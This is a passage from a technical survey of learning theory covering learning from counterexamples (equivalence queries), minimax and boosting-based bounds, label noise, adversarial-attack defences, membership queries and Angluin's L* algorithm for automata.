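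An adversary that always returns the guessed point is not symmetric. If the learner submits point 5 and the target is 9, it returns 5, but if the learner submits 9 and the target is 5, it returns 9. In both cases it reports the false positive and omits the false negative. People can give similarly one-sided feedback without meaning to mislead. Spam filter users, for example, might complain whenever the filter blocks a real message but rarely when it lets spam through.

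### The minimax proof

Braverman and colleagues prove that for any finite class and any symmetric adversary, a proper learner needs at most 2L + 1 queries on average, including the accepted one. The proof treats each round as a game over the version space V. The learner picks a hypothesis h from V, and an opponent picks a target c from V. The opponent's payoff, Payoff(h, c), is 0 if h = c, and otherwise is the probability that the counterexample leaves the Littlestone dimension of the version space unchanged.

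The payoffs for h against c and for c against h satisfy

Payoff(h, c) + Payoff(c, h) ≤ 1.

Because the adversary is symmetric, the counterexample x has the same distribution in both cases. If c is the target, the rules that agree with c on x remain, and if h is the target, those that agree with h remain. As in the proof for Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, these two groups cannot both have the full dimension of V, so each possible x counts towards at most one of the two payoffs.

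If the opponent draws its target at random from a distribution the learner knows, the learner can draw its hypothesis from the same distribution. Any two rules are then as likely to be drawn in one order as in the other, so the average payoff is at most 1/2. Bhatia uses this strategy when the target comes from a known distribution. The learner updates the distribution after each counterexample, draws its next guess from it, and needs log₂ n counterexamples on average.

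Usually the learner has no such distribution. Von Neumann's minimax theorem shows that, in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who commits to its probabilities first can guarantee as good an average result as one who responds to the opponent's probabilities. The learner can keep the average payoff to at most 1/2 by responding, so there is also a single set of probabilities over V that keeps it to at most 1/2 against every target.

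With these probabilities, each query either ends the search or has at least an even chance of lowering the dimension. Let E(k) be the expected number of remaining queries, in the worst case, when the dimension is k. At dimension 0 only the target is left, so E(0) = 1. For larger k,

E(k) ≤ 1 + ½E(k) + ½E(k−1),

which rearranges to E(k) ≤ E(k−1) + 2. Starting from dimension L, the total is at most 2L + 1.

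For the single-point rules, the theorem gives 3 queries, the same as with the coin. For the 1,024 thresholds it gives 21, more than the 11 that the median learner needs even against a worst-case adversary. The theorem is useful for classes in which proper learners are at a large disadvantage, and thresholds are not such a class.

The learner has to randomize because some symmetric adversaries produce cycles. For example, with three single-point rules, an adversary could return point 1 when the hypothesis and target are points 1 and 2, point 2 when they are 2 and 3, and point 3 when they are 3 and 1. Whichever point the learner guesses, there is one target for which the adversary returns the guessed point. If the learner guesses each point with probability 1/3, this happens only a third of the time, whatever the target.

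Braverman and colleagues also give a short proof for a deterministic learner against random counterexamples. Each surviving rule has some probability of giving a random input a label that, if correct, would leave the dimension unchanged. The learner submits the rule with the highest such probability. For single-point rules, this means guessing the rarest point. Whether such a learner exists for every symmetric adversary is an open question.

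The proof treats each round separately, so it still holds if the adversary changes the target between rounds, provided the new target agrees with all the labels already given.

### What the learner must know, and why the class must be finite

To work out the payoffs, the learner has to know how the adversary chooses its counterexamples. Suppose the adversary returns the smallest point of disagreement. A learner that guesses point 1,024 is either right or receives the target as its first counterexample, because the target is the smaller of the two points. If the adversary goes from the largest point down instead, a learner that always guesses the largest remaining point gets its own guess back every time and may need 1,023 counterexamples. (Learners that do not know the distribution of random counterexamples need other methods, which the next section covers.)

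If the points are all the whole numbers, the learner cannot guess the largest point because there is none. The game then resembles one where two players each name a number and the larger number wins. Whatever probabilities the learner uses, the target can be so large that the learner almost certainly names a smaller number, and the minimax theorem does not hold.

Random counterexamples run into the same problem. Braverman and colleagues give each number m a probability of 2^−m, so there is no rarest point to guess. If the learner guesses 5 and the target is 30, the adversary returns 5 except about once in 33 million times. A target far enough out can make the expected number of queries arbitrarily large, even though L is only 1. Chase and colleagues show that if the target is drawn from a known distribution over a countable class, a learner can keep the expected number of queries, averaged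 over targets, to order L up to logarithmic factors. The learner starts with a finite set of rules that holds most of the probability and enlarges the set whenever the search fails.

For finite classes, no learner can do much better than 2L + 1 queries against every symmetric adversary, because Braverman and colleagues construct one that forces at least L/2 on average. This adversary follows the hypothesis and the target down a complete mistake tree of depth L and returns the input where their paths diverge. If the target's path is random, the paths diverge at the top with probability 1/2, one level down with probability 1/4, and so on, so each counterexample takes the learner down by at most two levels on average.

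Other symmetric adversaries can be much easier to learn from. With the 1,024 thresholds, L is 10, but if the adversary always returns the leftmost disagreement, the learner can find the threshold with one counterexample by submitting "all negative". A random adversary is almost as helpful if each point is a thousand times as likely as the one to its right, because the first counterexample to "all negative" is then the threshold at least 99.9% of the time.

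### Counterexamples without the correct label

People who flag a chatbot's answer as wrong often don't supply the right one. With k > 2 possible labels, this feedback rules out only one of them. Braverman and colleagues prove that with such feedback, a proper learner for a finite class needs an expected number of queries of order at most L·k·log k against any symmetric adversary.

The learner does not know the correct label of each counterexample, so it can no longer keep only the rules that give that label. Instead, it keeps a collection of predictors, one for each way of labelling the counterexamples received so far. Each predictor applies Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm to the rules that fit its labelling. When a submitted label turns out to be wrong, the learner lowers the weight of the predictors that gave that label and raises the weight of those that gave a different one,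 with the largest relative increase for those that had little weight. It then draws its next hypothesis from the minimax strategy of a game that depends on both weights and dimensions.

In this game, the learner makes progress if the one predictor with all the correct labels gains weight or falls in dimension. Its dimension can fall at most L times, and between two falls its weight can rise only about k times, up to a logarithmic factor.

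For some classes no learner can improve on this order. In an example from Braverman and colleagues, an input is a list of L whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number. The target is a secret list of the same kind, not all zeros. It labels an input by multiplying each number by the secret number in the same position, adding the products and taking the remainder after division by p. There are p possible remainders, so k equals p. Any two different rules disagree on all but a fraction 1/p of the inputs. A random counterexample could therefore be almost any input, and it gives the learner very little information about the target.

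With p = 11 and L = 3, there are 1,330 possible targets, so identifying one takes about 10.4 bits. An unlabelled counterexample provides about 0.14 bits, so the learner needs roughly 75 of them. If the adversary also gave the correct labels, 7 queries would be enough on average. For other classes the factor k·log k may be too high, and finding a bound that is exact for every class is still an open problem.

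### Helpful teachers

Kumar and colleagues study a teacher that wants the learner to succeed. The teacher knows the target and how the learner picks its hypotheses, and it returns the counterexample that shortens the process most. Suppose each rule requires some of 20 features to be present and ignores the rest, and the target requires three. The learner starts by requiring all 20 and always submits the rule with the most conditions that fits the counterexamples so far. The teacher can show it an input that has only the three required features. The target accepts this input, so the other 17 features are not required, and the learner's next hypothesis is correct.

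One counterexample is always enough for this class, and two are enough for boxes with sides parallel to the axes, in any number of dimensions. A worst-case adversary could make the learner delete the 17 conditions one by one by showing it inputs with just one feature missing. For random counterexamples, Kumar and colleagues also state a lower bound proportional to the number of features, but this can only hold for unfavourable distributions, such as one where every input lacks exactly one feature. If all 2^20 inputs are equally likely, each counterexample removes about half of the remaining unnecessary conditions, so about five counterexamples are enough.

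If the learner may submit any rule that fits the data, the number of counterexamples a helpful teacher needs is the teaching dimension of the class, which is the number of labelled examples needed to single out the target that requires the most. For thresholds it is 2, however finely spaced they are, because the last negative point and the first positive one identify the threshold. For learners that rank all rules in a well-chosen fixed order and always submit the highest-ranked rule that fits the data, Kumar and colleagues obtain a bound of order d², where d is the VC dimension.

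With more flexible learners, the teacher could encode the target in its choice of counterexample. Kumar and colleagues prevent this by requiring the learner to keep its preferred hypothesis as long as new examples agree with it.

### Program synthesis

Engineers who generate programs automatically often use a similar loop. A synthesizer proposes a program, and a verifier searches for behaviour that breaks the specification. Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, point out that engineers design the verifier too, so they can choose what kind of counterexample it returns. They compare counterexamples that are arbitrary, the smallest possible, below a fixed size, or smaller than the largest correct example so far.

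If there are infinitely many candidate programs and the only question is whether the synthesizer ever settles on the right one, however long it takes, then the smallest counterexamples don't let it learn anything it couldn't learn from arbitrary ones. This is compatible with the single-point example, where a known order reduces the number of counterexamples from 1,023 to 1 but the learner finds the target either way. If counterexamples must be smaller than an earlier correct example, a synthesizer with unlimited memory can learn fewer families of programs than it can from arbitrary counterexamples. With limited memory, however, it can learn some families that it could not learn from arbitrary counterexamples.

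Jha and Seshia show that, for finite classes, the teaching dimension is a lower bound on the number of counterexamples a synthesizer needs. The threshold learner whose adversary goes from left to right needs only one counterexample, although the teaching dimension is 2. It gets below the bound because it knows the order and can infer, in addition to the label it receives, that its hypothesis was right on every point the adversary passed over.

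## Reaching low average error when the data distribution is unknown

To decide which hypothesis to submit, the learners in the previous section had to know how the adversary picks its counterexamples. For an adversary that picks them at random, that meant knowing the data distribution, which a learner rarely does in practice. But a learner also rarely has to identify the target exactly. Głuch and Urbanke study a learner that knows only its hypothesis class, which contains the target and has VC dimension d. The learner must reach an error of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ, and it may be improper. The adversary returns random counterexamples, as in Angluin and Dohrn's model.

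For any ε below 1/32, they prove that a number of counterexamples of order

(d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/ε)

is enough, with logarithms to base 2. From random examples, the same task takes order d/ε in the worst case. This is the most direct comparison between an adversary and a fixed dataset, because the goal, the learner's prior knowledge and the data distribution are the same on both sides. The bound also depends on d and not on the Littlestone dimension L, so it covers classes such as the thresholds on the real line, where L is infinite.

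### Thresholds again

For thresholds, the simple learner from the first section, which sets its threshold at the smallest positive example so far, does far better than the general bound. Suppose it starts with "all negative" and receives random counterexamples. Its threshold is never too low, so its errors always form one stretch, from the true threshold up to its own. Each counterexample falls at a random place in this stretch, and the learner moves its threshold there. On average, this removes at least half of the remaining error.

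The learner needs at most 5.6 counterexamples on average to bring its error below 1%. Nine are enough with 95% confidence, while a learner given random examples needs 300 for the same confidence. To reach an error of one in a million, the learner needs at most about 15 counterexamples on average, while the one given random examples needs about 3 million for 95% confidence. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution, and the thresholds can be arbitrarily close together.

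Thresholds are easy because this learner never creates a new error when it corrects an old one. In most classes, a rule that fits the latest counterexamples may be wrong on inputs the previous rule got right.

### The step that would halve the error

Suppose the learner has a hypothesis h with error η. It asks for a batch of counterexamples, which are random draws from the region where h is wrong, and looks for a rule h′ in the class that agrees with all of them. The PAC bound holds for any distribution, including this one, so a batch of order d is enough to bring the error of h′ within the region down to 1/2. If the learner could follow h wherever h is right and h′ wherever h is wrong, its error would be at most η/2. Seven steps like this would bring any error below 1%, and reaching error ε would take order d·log(1/ε) counterexamples.

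The learner cannot build this combined rule because it doesn't know where h is wrong. If it did, it could recover the target by reversing h's labels there. It cannot just replace h with h′ either. Suppose the true threshold is 400 and h has threshold 700. All the counterexamples lie between 400 and 699 and have positive labels, so h′ could be the rule "everything positive", which agrees with all of them. This rule corrects all 300 of h's errors but mislabels the 399 points below 400.

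### What the method takes from boosting

Boosting methods combine several mediocre rules into a good one. In Robert Schapire's original 1990 method, the learner trains three rules and takes a majority vote. It trains the first rule on ordinary examples, the second on a mixture in which the first rule is right on half of the examples, and the third only on inputs where the first two disagree. If each rule has error α on its own training distribution, the vote's error is at most 3α² − 2α³. For example, if each rule has 10% error, the vote has at most 2.8%.

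With random examples, producing the mixture takes more draws as the first rule improves, because an input that the rule gets wrong turns up only once in 1/α draws. Bshouty and Gavinsky, in *PAC = PAExact and other Equivalent Models in Learning* (2002), produce the mixture with equivalence queries. To get an input that the first rule gets wrong, the learner submits that rule. To get one that the rule gets right, it submits the rule with all its labels reversed, because every counterexample to the reversed rule is an input that the original gets right.

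Bshouty and Gavinsky use this to show that if an efficient algorithm can PAC-learn a class, then an efficient algorithm can also learn it from random counterexamples to a negligible error, which shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the problem size. *Exploring Learnability Between Exact and PAC*, by Bshouty, Jackson and Tamon, introduced the model in which the goal is negligible error.

Allowing some error matters a great deal for efficient learning. Owshanko and Gavinsky, in *PExact = Exact Learning*, prove that when the learner must identify the target exactly under any distribution, random counterexamples make no more classes efficiently learnable than worst-case ones do. One reason is that the distribution may make each input far more likely than all later ones together, so that a random counterexample is nearly always the first disagreement in a fixed order. They run many copies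 of a learner that works for every such order and submit the copies' majority vote. Any counterexample to the vote is also a counterexample to at least half of the copies, so even a malicious adversary cannot mislead most of them for long. Under the standard assumption that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert), some classes have efficient PAC learners but no efficient exact ones.

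### The algorithm

Głuch and Urbanke's learner collects a long sequence of rules from the class and combines them by vote. For each input, it keeps a tally in which the first rule counts for 1, and each later rule adds 2 if it labels the input positive and subtracts 2 if it labels it negative. The learner predicts positive if the tally is above zero and negative if it is below. The tally is always odd, so there are no ties, and its distance from zero measures the confidence of the prediction.

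Each round has three steps:

1. The learner submits the current vote and receives a batch of counterexamples.
2. For each confidence level 1, 3, 5 and so on, it submits the current vote with the labels reversed on all inputs at that level, and receives another batch.
3. It finds a rule in the class that agrees with all the batches from this round, and adds the rule to the vote.

The first batch makes the new rule mostly right where the vote is wrong, because with high probability any rule that agrees with the batch is right on at least 15/16 of the vote's error region. With the constants in *Notes on CSPs and Polymorphisms* (2022), this guarantee takes about 1,000 examples per unit of d.

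The second step protects the inputs on which the vote is already right, using the reversal trick from boosting. The learner reverses one confidence level at a time because the levels differ greatly in size. Late in the process, nearly all inputs have a large tally in the right direction. If the learner reversed everything at once, the batch would contain almost no inputs on which the vote is only just right, where a single bad rule can make the vote wrong. With separate batches, the new rule is right on at least 15/16 of each level, except for levels the learner can ignore because the inputs the vote gets right there have very little probability compared with the vote's remaining errors.

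The learner also clips the tally to the range from −B to B, where B grows in proportion to log(1/ε). Without clipping, a small region could stay wrong because the batches rarely contain inputs from it, and its tally would move further and further in the wrong direction. Once the learner had corrected its other errors, this region would account for most of the remaining error, so the batches would contain many inputs from it, but the new rules would have to outvote all the old ones. For an error of 1%, B is 71, and with clipping, 36 correct votes in a row are enough to reverse even the most confident mistake.

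### Where the ninth power comes from

*Adversarial Robustness* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, contains the full proofs. To show that the error falls, Głuch and Urbanke track how probability moves along the odd numbers from −B to B. An input's position is its tally, with the sign chosen so that positive means wrong and negative means correct. In each round, at least 15/16 of the probability on the positive side moves two places towards the negative side. At every well-populated negative position, at most 1/16 of the probability moves the other way.

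The vote may start out confidently wrong on the inputs it gets wrong, so it can take about B rounds to correct a substantial part of them. The proof measures progress with a weighted sum that counts inputs the vote gets wrong in full, and counts those it gets right less as the vote on them becomes more confident. Each stretch of B rounds is guaranteed to reduce this sum only by a fraction of order 1/B. Reducing it from 1 to about ε therefore takes order B² stretches, or B³ rounds.

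Each round has order B batches. A batch has order B⁴·d examples, because the correct inputs at a level may make up as little as 1/(2B⁴) of the counterexamples that the learner gets by reversing it. Multiplying the number of rounds, the batches per round and the examples per batch gives B⁸·d, or d·log⁸(1/ε). The stated bound has a ninth power because it is rounded up to absorb a small extra term that keeps the total risk of failure over all the batches below δ.

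### How small ε has to be

If the tolerated error goes from ε to ε², then 1/ε becomes 1/ε², while log⁹(1/ε) grows by a factor of 2⁹ = 512. The logarithmic bound therefore has a large advantage for tiny ε, but going from 1% to 0.01% error multiplies the random learner's requirement by only 100, which is less than 512. Ignoring constants, log⁹(1/ε) is smaller than 1/ε only when ε is below about 2^−51, or one error in two quadrillion inputs.

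The following table gives the number of examples per unit of d with all constants set to 1.

| Bound | ε = 1% | ε = 10⁻⁶ | ε = 10⁻¹⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples, d/ε | 100 | 1 million | 10¹⁸ |
| Głuch and Urbanke, d·log⁹(1/ε) | 25 million | 500 billion | 10¹⁶ |
| Bshouty and Gavinsky, main term d·log⁵(1/ε) | 13,000 | 3.1 million | 760 million |
| Conjecture, d·log(1/ε) | 7 | 20 | 60 |

The algorithm as written needs even more counterexamples, because B must be larger than log(1/ε). For thresholds at 1% error and 95% confidence, again with the unspecified constants set to 1, it would need about 10¹⁶ counterexamples, while the simple learner above needs nine. Głuch and Urbanke did not optimize the power because they wanted to keep the proof simple. The theorem shows that the factor 1/ε is avoidable for every class of finite VC dimension, but the algorithm is not a practical way to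 save data.

The third row comes from a second construction in Bshouty and Gavinsky's paper. The learner works in about log(1/ε) stages, each of which halves the error. In each stage it builds a kind of flowchart with order log²(1/ε) tests and trains each test on the inputs that reach it. To get examples from a small group of inputs, it submits a hypothesis that uses its best rule so far on all inputs outside the group, so a good share of the counterexamples come from inside. Each example may still take order log²(1/ε) queries. If a PAC learner needs w examples to reach a fixed, moderate error, the construction uses order w·log⁵(1/ε) + log⁶(1/ε) queries in total, where w is of order d for a class with VC dimension d.

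Głuch and Urbanke write that a direct application of Bshouty and Gavinsky's technique gives nothing better than d/ε. They seem to overlook this second construction, which had already replaced 1/ε with a power of log(1/ε) lower than the ninth. The construction does require hypotheses that label some inputs by coin toss, and Bshouty and Gavinsky left open whether a learner could do without them. Głuch and Urbanke's learner submits only deterministic rules, which may be their theorem's main advance over the 2002 result. Owshanko and Gavinsky mention that Bshouty later published a simpler booster with a better error factor.

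Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that the true number is of order d·log(1/ε), the same as for the halving step that the learner cannot compute. They think that getting below d·log²(1/ε) would take a new algorithm. An older result gives the conjecture some support. Bshouty and Gavinsky report that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994) studied a learner that predicts the labels of a random stream of inputs, and that its error after M mistakes is 2^(−O(M/d)), which corresponds to order d·log(1/ε) mistakes. This does not settle the conjecture directly, because a learner watching a stream also sees the inputs it gets right, while an equivalence query returns only errors. In 2026, Braverman and colleagues still cited the 2021 theorem as the result for unknown distributions. They ask how many equivalence queries a learner could save if it also had unlabelled random inputs.

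The VC dimension is often a poor guide to how much data a practical method needs, and for neural networks it usually gives a far too pessimistic estimate. Głuch and Urbanke therefore point out that their algorithm can also boost other learning procedures. If a procedure reaches an error of 1/16 with n examples, the boosted version reaches error ε with n times a power of log(1/ε). However, the procedure must reach an error of 1/16 on each distribution of counterexamples, and these consist largely of inputs that the earlier rules got wrong. A method that does well on typical data may do badly on them.

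### Who searches for the errors

The theorem counts only the counterexamples the learner receives, not the work of finding them. An adversary that checks random inputs against their correct labels needs an average of 1/η labelled inputs to find one mistake in a hypothesis with error η. This number grows as the learner improves and η falls.

Suppose the ideal halving step were possible and took k counterexamples each time. Going from an error of 50% to below 1% takes six steps, so the learner receives 6k counterexamples. An adversary that searches at random checks 2 labelled inputs for each counterexample in the first step, then 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, for a total of 126k. For general ε the total is roughly between k/ε and 2k/ε, depending on how close 1/ε is to a power of two. Since k is of order d, the adversary uses order d/ε labelled inputs, the same order as the learner would have needed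 without it.

The threshold learner, for example, moves its threshold only when an example contradicts its current hypothesis, so it doesn't matter whether an adversary picks out the counterexamples or the learner finds them by going through the random examples itself. Of the 300 random examples that guarantee 1% error, only about six change the threshold. The adversary saves the learner from looking at the other 294 or so, but someone still has to label them.

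The adversary saves labels only if it can find errors with less work than labeling examples to look for them. In some applications, errors become apparent without a search. If a machine misreads the addresses on 1% of parcels, the misdelivered ones come back, and nobody has to check the other 99%. Braverman and colleagues also have in mind deployed systems whose users flag bad answers. Users can do this in the course of their ordinary work, provided they can recognize a mistake.

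The theorem requires random draws from all the errors, but searches that take little effort tend to find some errors more easily than others. For example, perhaps only parcels with a return address come back, or an attack program keeps finding variants of one failure. In the extreme case, the adversary repeats one rare input until the learner gets it right, then moves to another equally rare one, and the average error hardly changes. The faster an adversary finds errors by looking in promising places, the less its counterexamples resemble random ones, unless it also knows how likely inputs are to come from each place.

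Braverman and colleagues note that if a random search finds its first counterexample only after n inputs, the hypothesis probably has an error of about 1/n. The learner cannot tell from the counterexample alone whether its error is 10% or one in a billion, so an adversary that also reports n gives it a rough idea of when to stop.

### Wrong labels

The theorem also assumes that every label is correct. A few wrong labels are a modest problem when examples are random, but a search for counterexamples picks out mislabeled examples, because a correct prediction disagrees with a wrong label.

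Suppose that 10,000 random inputs each have one of two possible labels, and that 2% of the recorded labels are wrong, independently of everything else. The current hypothesis is wrong on 1% of the inputs. Of the 100 inputs it gets wrong, 98 have a correct label and show up as counterexamples, while the other two have a wrong label that matches the hypothesis. Of the 9,900 inputs it gets right, 198 have a wrong label and also look like counterexamples. So 198 of the 296 apparent counterexamples, about two thirds, are label noise.

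As the learner improves, noise makes up a larger share of the apparent counterexamples. The share is about 16% when the hypothesis is wrong on 10% of inputs, half when it is wrong exactly as often as the labels, and 95% when it is wrong on 0.1% of inputs. The third step of each round in Głuch and Urbanke's algorithm then fails, because the target contradicts much of the batch and the class may contain no rule that agrees with all of it. As in the agnostic setting, the adversary can also keep rejecting hypotheses forever, including the target.

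One remedy is to get a second label for every apparent counterexample and keep only those where the second label confirms the first. In the example, this takes 296 extra labels. If the second labels are also wrong 2% of the time, about 96 genuine counterexamples and 4 false ones remain, so the share of noise drops from 67% to 4%. This works only if errors in the two labels are independent, and they may not be, because a second doctor may well misread the same scan as the first.

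Other researchers have included the noise in the learning model. In *A General Framework for Robust Interactive Learning*, a user either accepts the proposed model or points out a mistake. This feedback is correct with a fixed probability above 1/2 and may be arbitrarily misleading otherwise. Feedback from searching noisy labels doesn't meet this condition once the proposed model is more accurate than the labels. In *Robust Interactive Learning*, Balcan and Hanneke let the learner ask for mistakes under several kinds of label noise, including the agnostic setting. They give nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of queries, and their methods adapt to an unknown noise rate with almost no extra queries.

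### Attackers that teach the learner

Głuch and Urbanke also apply their theorem to security, where the adversary is an attacker that the learner wants to withstand. In each round, the attacker sees the submitted hypothesis, draws one random example, and returns any input, however different from the one it drew. A corollary guarantees that, with probability at least 2/3, within a number of rounds of order d times a power of log(1/ε), the learner reaches error ε, or submits a hypothesis for which the attacker's inputs do not follow the distribution of random counterexamples, or both. If the attacker always follows this distribution, its inputs therefore teach the learner to reach error ε with at least the same probability.

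The defence assumes that the attacker could not itself learn a rule with error ε from so few random examples. The attacker draws only one example per round, so if it always produced proper random counterexamples, it could run the learner's algorithm on them and learn such a rule. The assumption rules this out, so the attacker must fail to produce a proper random counterexample for at least one of the submitted hypotheses.

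The assumption is plausible for the hardest distributions, where every method needs order d/ε random examples, provided ε is small enough for the theorem to guarantee that fewer suffice. It fails for easier distributions and for an attacker that already has a nearly perfect rule of its own. Such an attacker can compare its rule with the learner's hypothesis, find almost all the errors, and return the one most similar to the input it drew. Głuch and Urbanke accept that there may be no defence against this attacker if most inputs have errors close to them.

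An attacker can do damage without meeting Głuch and Urbanke's definition. If it returns the same genuine error every time, it breaks the hypothesis in every round but doesn't follow the required distribution. They answer that a defender could mark that input as suspicious and, if the attacker then varied it slightly, learn to recognize the variations. In their view, the most dangerous attacker is one whose inputs have nothing in common except that the hypothesis gets them wrong. They called this attacker "strong" in the first version of the paper and "restricted" in the second, with the same definition. Both names make sense, since the attacker may change an input in any way but has to match a particular distribution overall.

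The corollary is not yet a complete defence. It doesn't identify the hypothesis on which the attacker fell short, which may be one with deliberately reversed labels that nobody would deploy. It also sets no lower limit on how far the attacker's inputs depart from the required distribution, so the departure may be too small to detect. Głuch and Urbanke suggest proving a version with such a limit and then building an attack detector, but they have not done so. They state that their result gives no provable defence for real systems.

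It is uncertain whether real attackers come close to the required distribution. Głuch and Urbanke's best example is an artificial task in which a model has to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. The model's errors form small caps on the spheres, and a standard attack lands roughly evenly across a cap because of the symmetry. They also argue that defences against attacks on real models keep failing because the attackers' inputs have no recognizable pattern. This is weaker evidence, since the inputs may have patterns that nobody has found yet. They also cite as support image experiments (described in a later section) where the attacker had to produce realistic inputs, but they acknowledge that those inputs may be distributed differently from random errors.

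## Inputs chosen by the learner instead of the adversary

An adversary returns inputs that the learner's hypothesis gets wrong. A learner that instead chooses inputs itself and asks for their labels has to guess where its mistakes are, so many answers only confirm what its hypothesis already gets right. However, labelling a given input usually takes less work than searching for an error.

Wang and Dughmi (2026) compare three kinds of learner in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. A passive learner gets the labels of random inputs. A pool-based active learner chooses which inputs to have labelled from a pool of unlabelled random inputs. A learner with membership queries can make up any input and ask for its label. These are called membership queries because a rule can be seen as the set of inputs it labels positive, and the learner asks whether an input is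 in that set. Even this learner needs some unlabelled random inputs, since otherwise all the probability might lie on inputs it never asks about. The comparison counts only labels, which makes sense if unlabelled inputs are easy to get.

### Binary search

A learner that chooses its own inputs can identify the target among the 1,024 thresholds with 10 labels by asking about the middle of the remaining range each time. A worst-case adversary can also force the learner to see 10 counterexamples, so for this class the adversary is no more useful than someone who answers the learner's questions.

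A pool works just as well when the threshold can be any real number and the learner doesn't know the distribution. The simple learner from the first section needs 300 labelled points for 1% error. An active learner can sort the same points without labels and then find the smallest positive one by binary search. There are 301 possible outcomes, including the one where no point is positive, so 9 labels are enough, the same number as with random counterexamples. For an error of one in a million, the learner needs a pool of 3 million points but only 22 labels.

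### A rare positive region

Binary search works for thresholds because each label determines the labels of all points on one side. Suppose instead that the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is positive only on one interval covering 2% of them. A negative label rules out only the intervals that contain that point. If the learner asks about 0.02, 0.04 and so on, it may get 48 negative answers before it finds the interval.

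With an adversary, the learner can submit the rule "everything is negative", and the counterexample has to be a point inside the interval. The learner can then find each end by binary search, using 7 labels per end to bring the total error below 1%. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016) note in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* that, in general, a learner that can only ask for labels needs order 1/ε of them to learn an interval, but order log(1/ε) once it knows one positive point. The single-point rules from the earlier sections show the same contrast.

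In other classes, a learner does better by choosing inputs than by receiving counterexamples. With the 1,000 three-digit codes, a worst-case adversary can make a proper learner submit 1,000 hypotheses. A learner that chooses inputs can ask whether the code begins with "0", then "1", and so on. This takes at most 9 labels for each digit, or 27 in total.

### Inputs outside the pool

Suppose the pool is 1,000 points spaced evenly around a circle, and the target is a straight line that separates the only positive point from the rest. A pool-based learner may need 999 labels, since each negative label rules out only one point.

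A learner with membership queries can ask about points off the circle. On a circle with the same centre and twice the radius, the line cuts off slightly more than a third of the circumference, so at least one of three evenly spaced points there is positive. From a positive point, the learner uses binary search to find one end of the positive arc. It knows the arc's length, so it can then work out which way the line faces. It needs about a dozen labels in total.

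Wang and Dughmi use a similar picture to explain why, for lines in the plane and an unknown distribution, a pool-based learner needs order 1/ε labels and a learner with membership queries needs only order log(1/ε). For pools and noiseless labels, they cite an exact criterion from Hanneke and Yang, the star number. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a base rule and, for each input, another rule that differs from the base rule on that input and none of the others. For an infinite class, order log(1/ε) labels are enough if the star number is finite, and the learner needs order 1/ε if it is infinite. Thresholds have star number 2, because only the labels of the nearest points on either side of the threshold can change separately. Intervals and lines in the plane have infinite star number.

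Nobody has found such a criterion for membership queries. Wang and Dughmi construct a class in which two well-chosen labels always determine the labels of a whole pool, but a learner that doesn't know which two to ask for needs a number of labels that grows as a power of 1/ε. They conjecture that for infinite classes, order log(1/ε) labels are enough exactly when some fixed number of queries can always halve the number of labellings still possible.

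A large pool can sometimes replace made-up inputs, because it contains a point close to almost any input the learner would have made up. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) works out the conditions for rules that split n-dimensional space with a flat boundary. Order n·log³n·log(n/(εδ)) labels are enough if random inputs can fall in every region of the space and have zero probability of falling exactly on any given flat boundary. The circle fails the first condition, since no pool drawn from it contains points off the circle. The pool may also have to be enormous. In three or more dimensions, for any pool size fixed in advance, there is a distribution that meets both conditions but for which the learner still needs order 1/ε labels.

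Membership queries usually change how many labels a class needs, and only rarely whether it can be learned at all. One exception is the model in Valiant's 1984 paper. Researchers usually cite the paper as the origin of PAC learning, but Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that it describes a different learner. This learner sees only positive random examples, can make membership queries, and must never label a negative input positive. It can learn flat boundaries in two or more dimensions only if it makes queries. From positive examples alone, it can safely label as positive only the convex region they span, and if they lie on a circle, that region contains no other point of the circle.

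### Angluin's algorithm for finite automata

Equivalence queries alone are not enough to learn finite automata efficiently, as an earlier section explained. Membership queries alone are not enough either. An automaton with 22 states can accept a single string of 20 bits and reject all others, like a combination lock, and the learner may have to try 1,048,575 strings to find it. Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, uses both kinds of query and runs in polynomial time.

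Suppose the target accepts a string of a's and b's if the number of a's is a multiple of three, including zero. It has three states, one for each remainder. The learner knows neither the rule nor the number of states. It keeps a table with a row for each string it is investigating and a column for each ending it attaches to them. Each cell records whether the target accepts the string followed by the ending, and the learner fills the cell with a membership query. The algorithm then runs as follows:

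1. The learner starts with the empty string and a single column for the string with nothing attached. The target accepts the empty string. The learner also asks about the one-letter extensions and finds that the target rejects a and accepts b. The row for a differs from the row for the empty string, so a must lead to a second state. The learner makes a one of its main strings and asks about aa and ab, both of which the target rejects.
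2. Every extension now has the same row as some main string, so the learner can build an automaton with one state for each different row. This automaton accepts until it reads the first a and rejects from then on. The learner submits it as an equivalence query.
3. The adversary returns aaa, which the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects. The learner makes aaa and all its beginnings main strings and asks about their extensions.
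4. The strings a and aa have the same row, since the target rejects both. With another a attached, however, the target rejects the first and accepts the second, so they cannot lead to the same state. The learner adds a column for the ending a, which separates them.
5. The table now has three different rows, and every extension matches a main string. The learner submits the resulting automaton, and the adversary accepts it.

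The final table contains these entries:

| String | Nothing attached | With a attached | State (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | 0 |
| a | reject | reject | 1 |
| aa | reject | accept | 2 |
| aaa | accept | reject | 0 |
| b | accept | reject | 0 |
| ab | reject | reject | 1 |
| aab | reject | accept | 2 |
| aaaa | reject | reject | 1 |
| aaab | accept | reject | 0 |

The learner gets the transitions from the table. For example, reading an a after aa gives aaa, which has the same row as the empty string, so the automaton returns to its starting state. The whole run takes 13 membership queries and 2 equivalence queries.

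Two strings with different rows lead to different states of the target, so the table never has more different rows than the target has states. Every counterexample produces at least one new row, so the learner needs at most s equivalence queries for a target with s states. It also makes at most on the order of k·m·s² membership queries, where k is the number of letters and m is the length of the longest counterexample.

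Without the equivalence query, the learner would have stopped at step 2, because nothing in its table suggested a third state. For the 20-bit lock, the counterexample to "reject everything" is the one accepted string, and the learner can then use membership queries to find the rest of the automaton.

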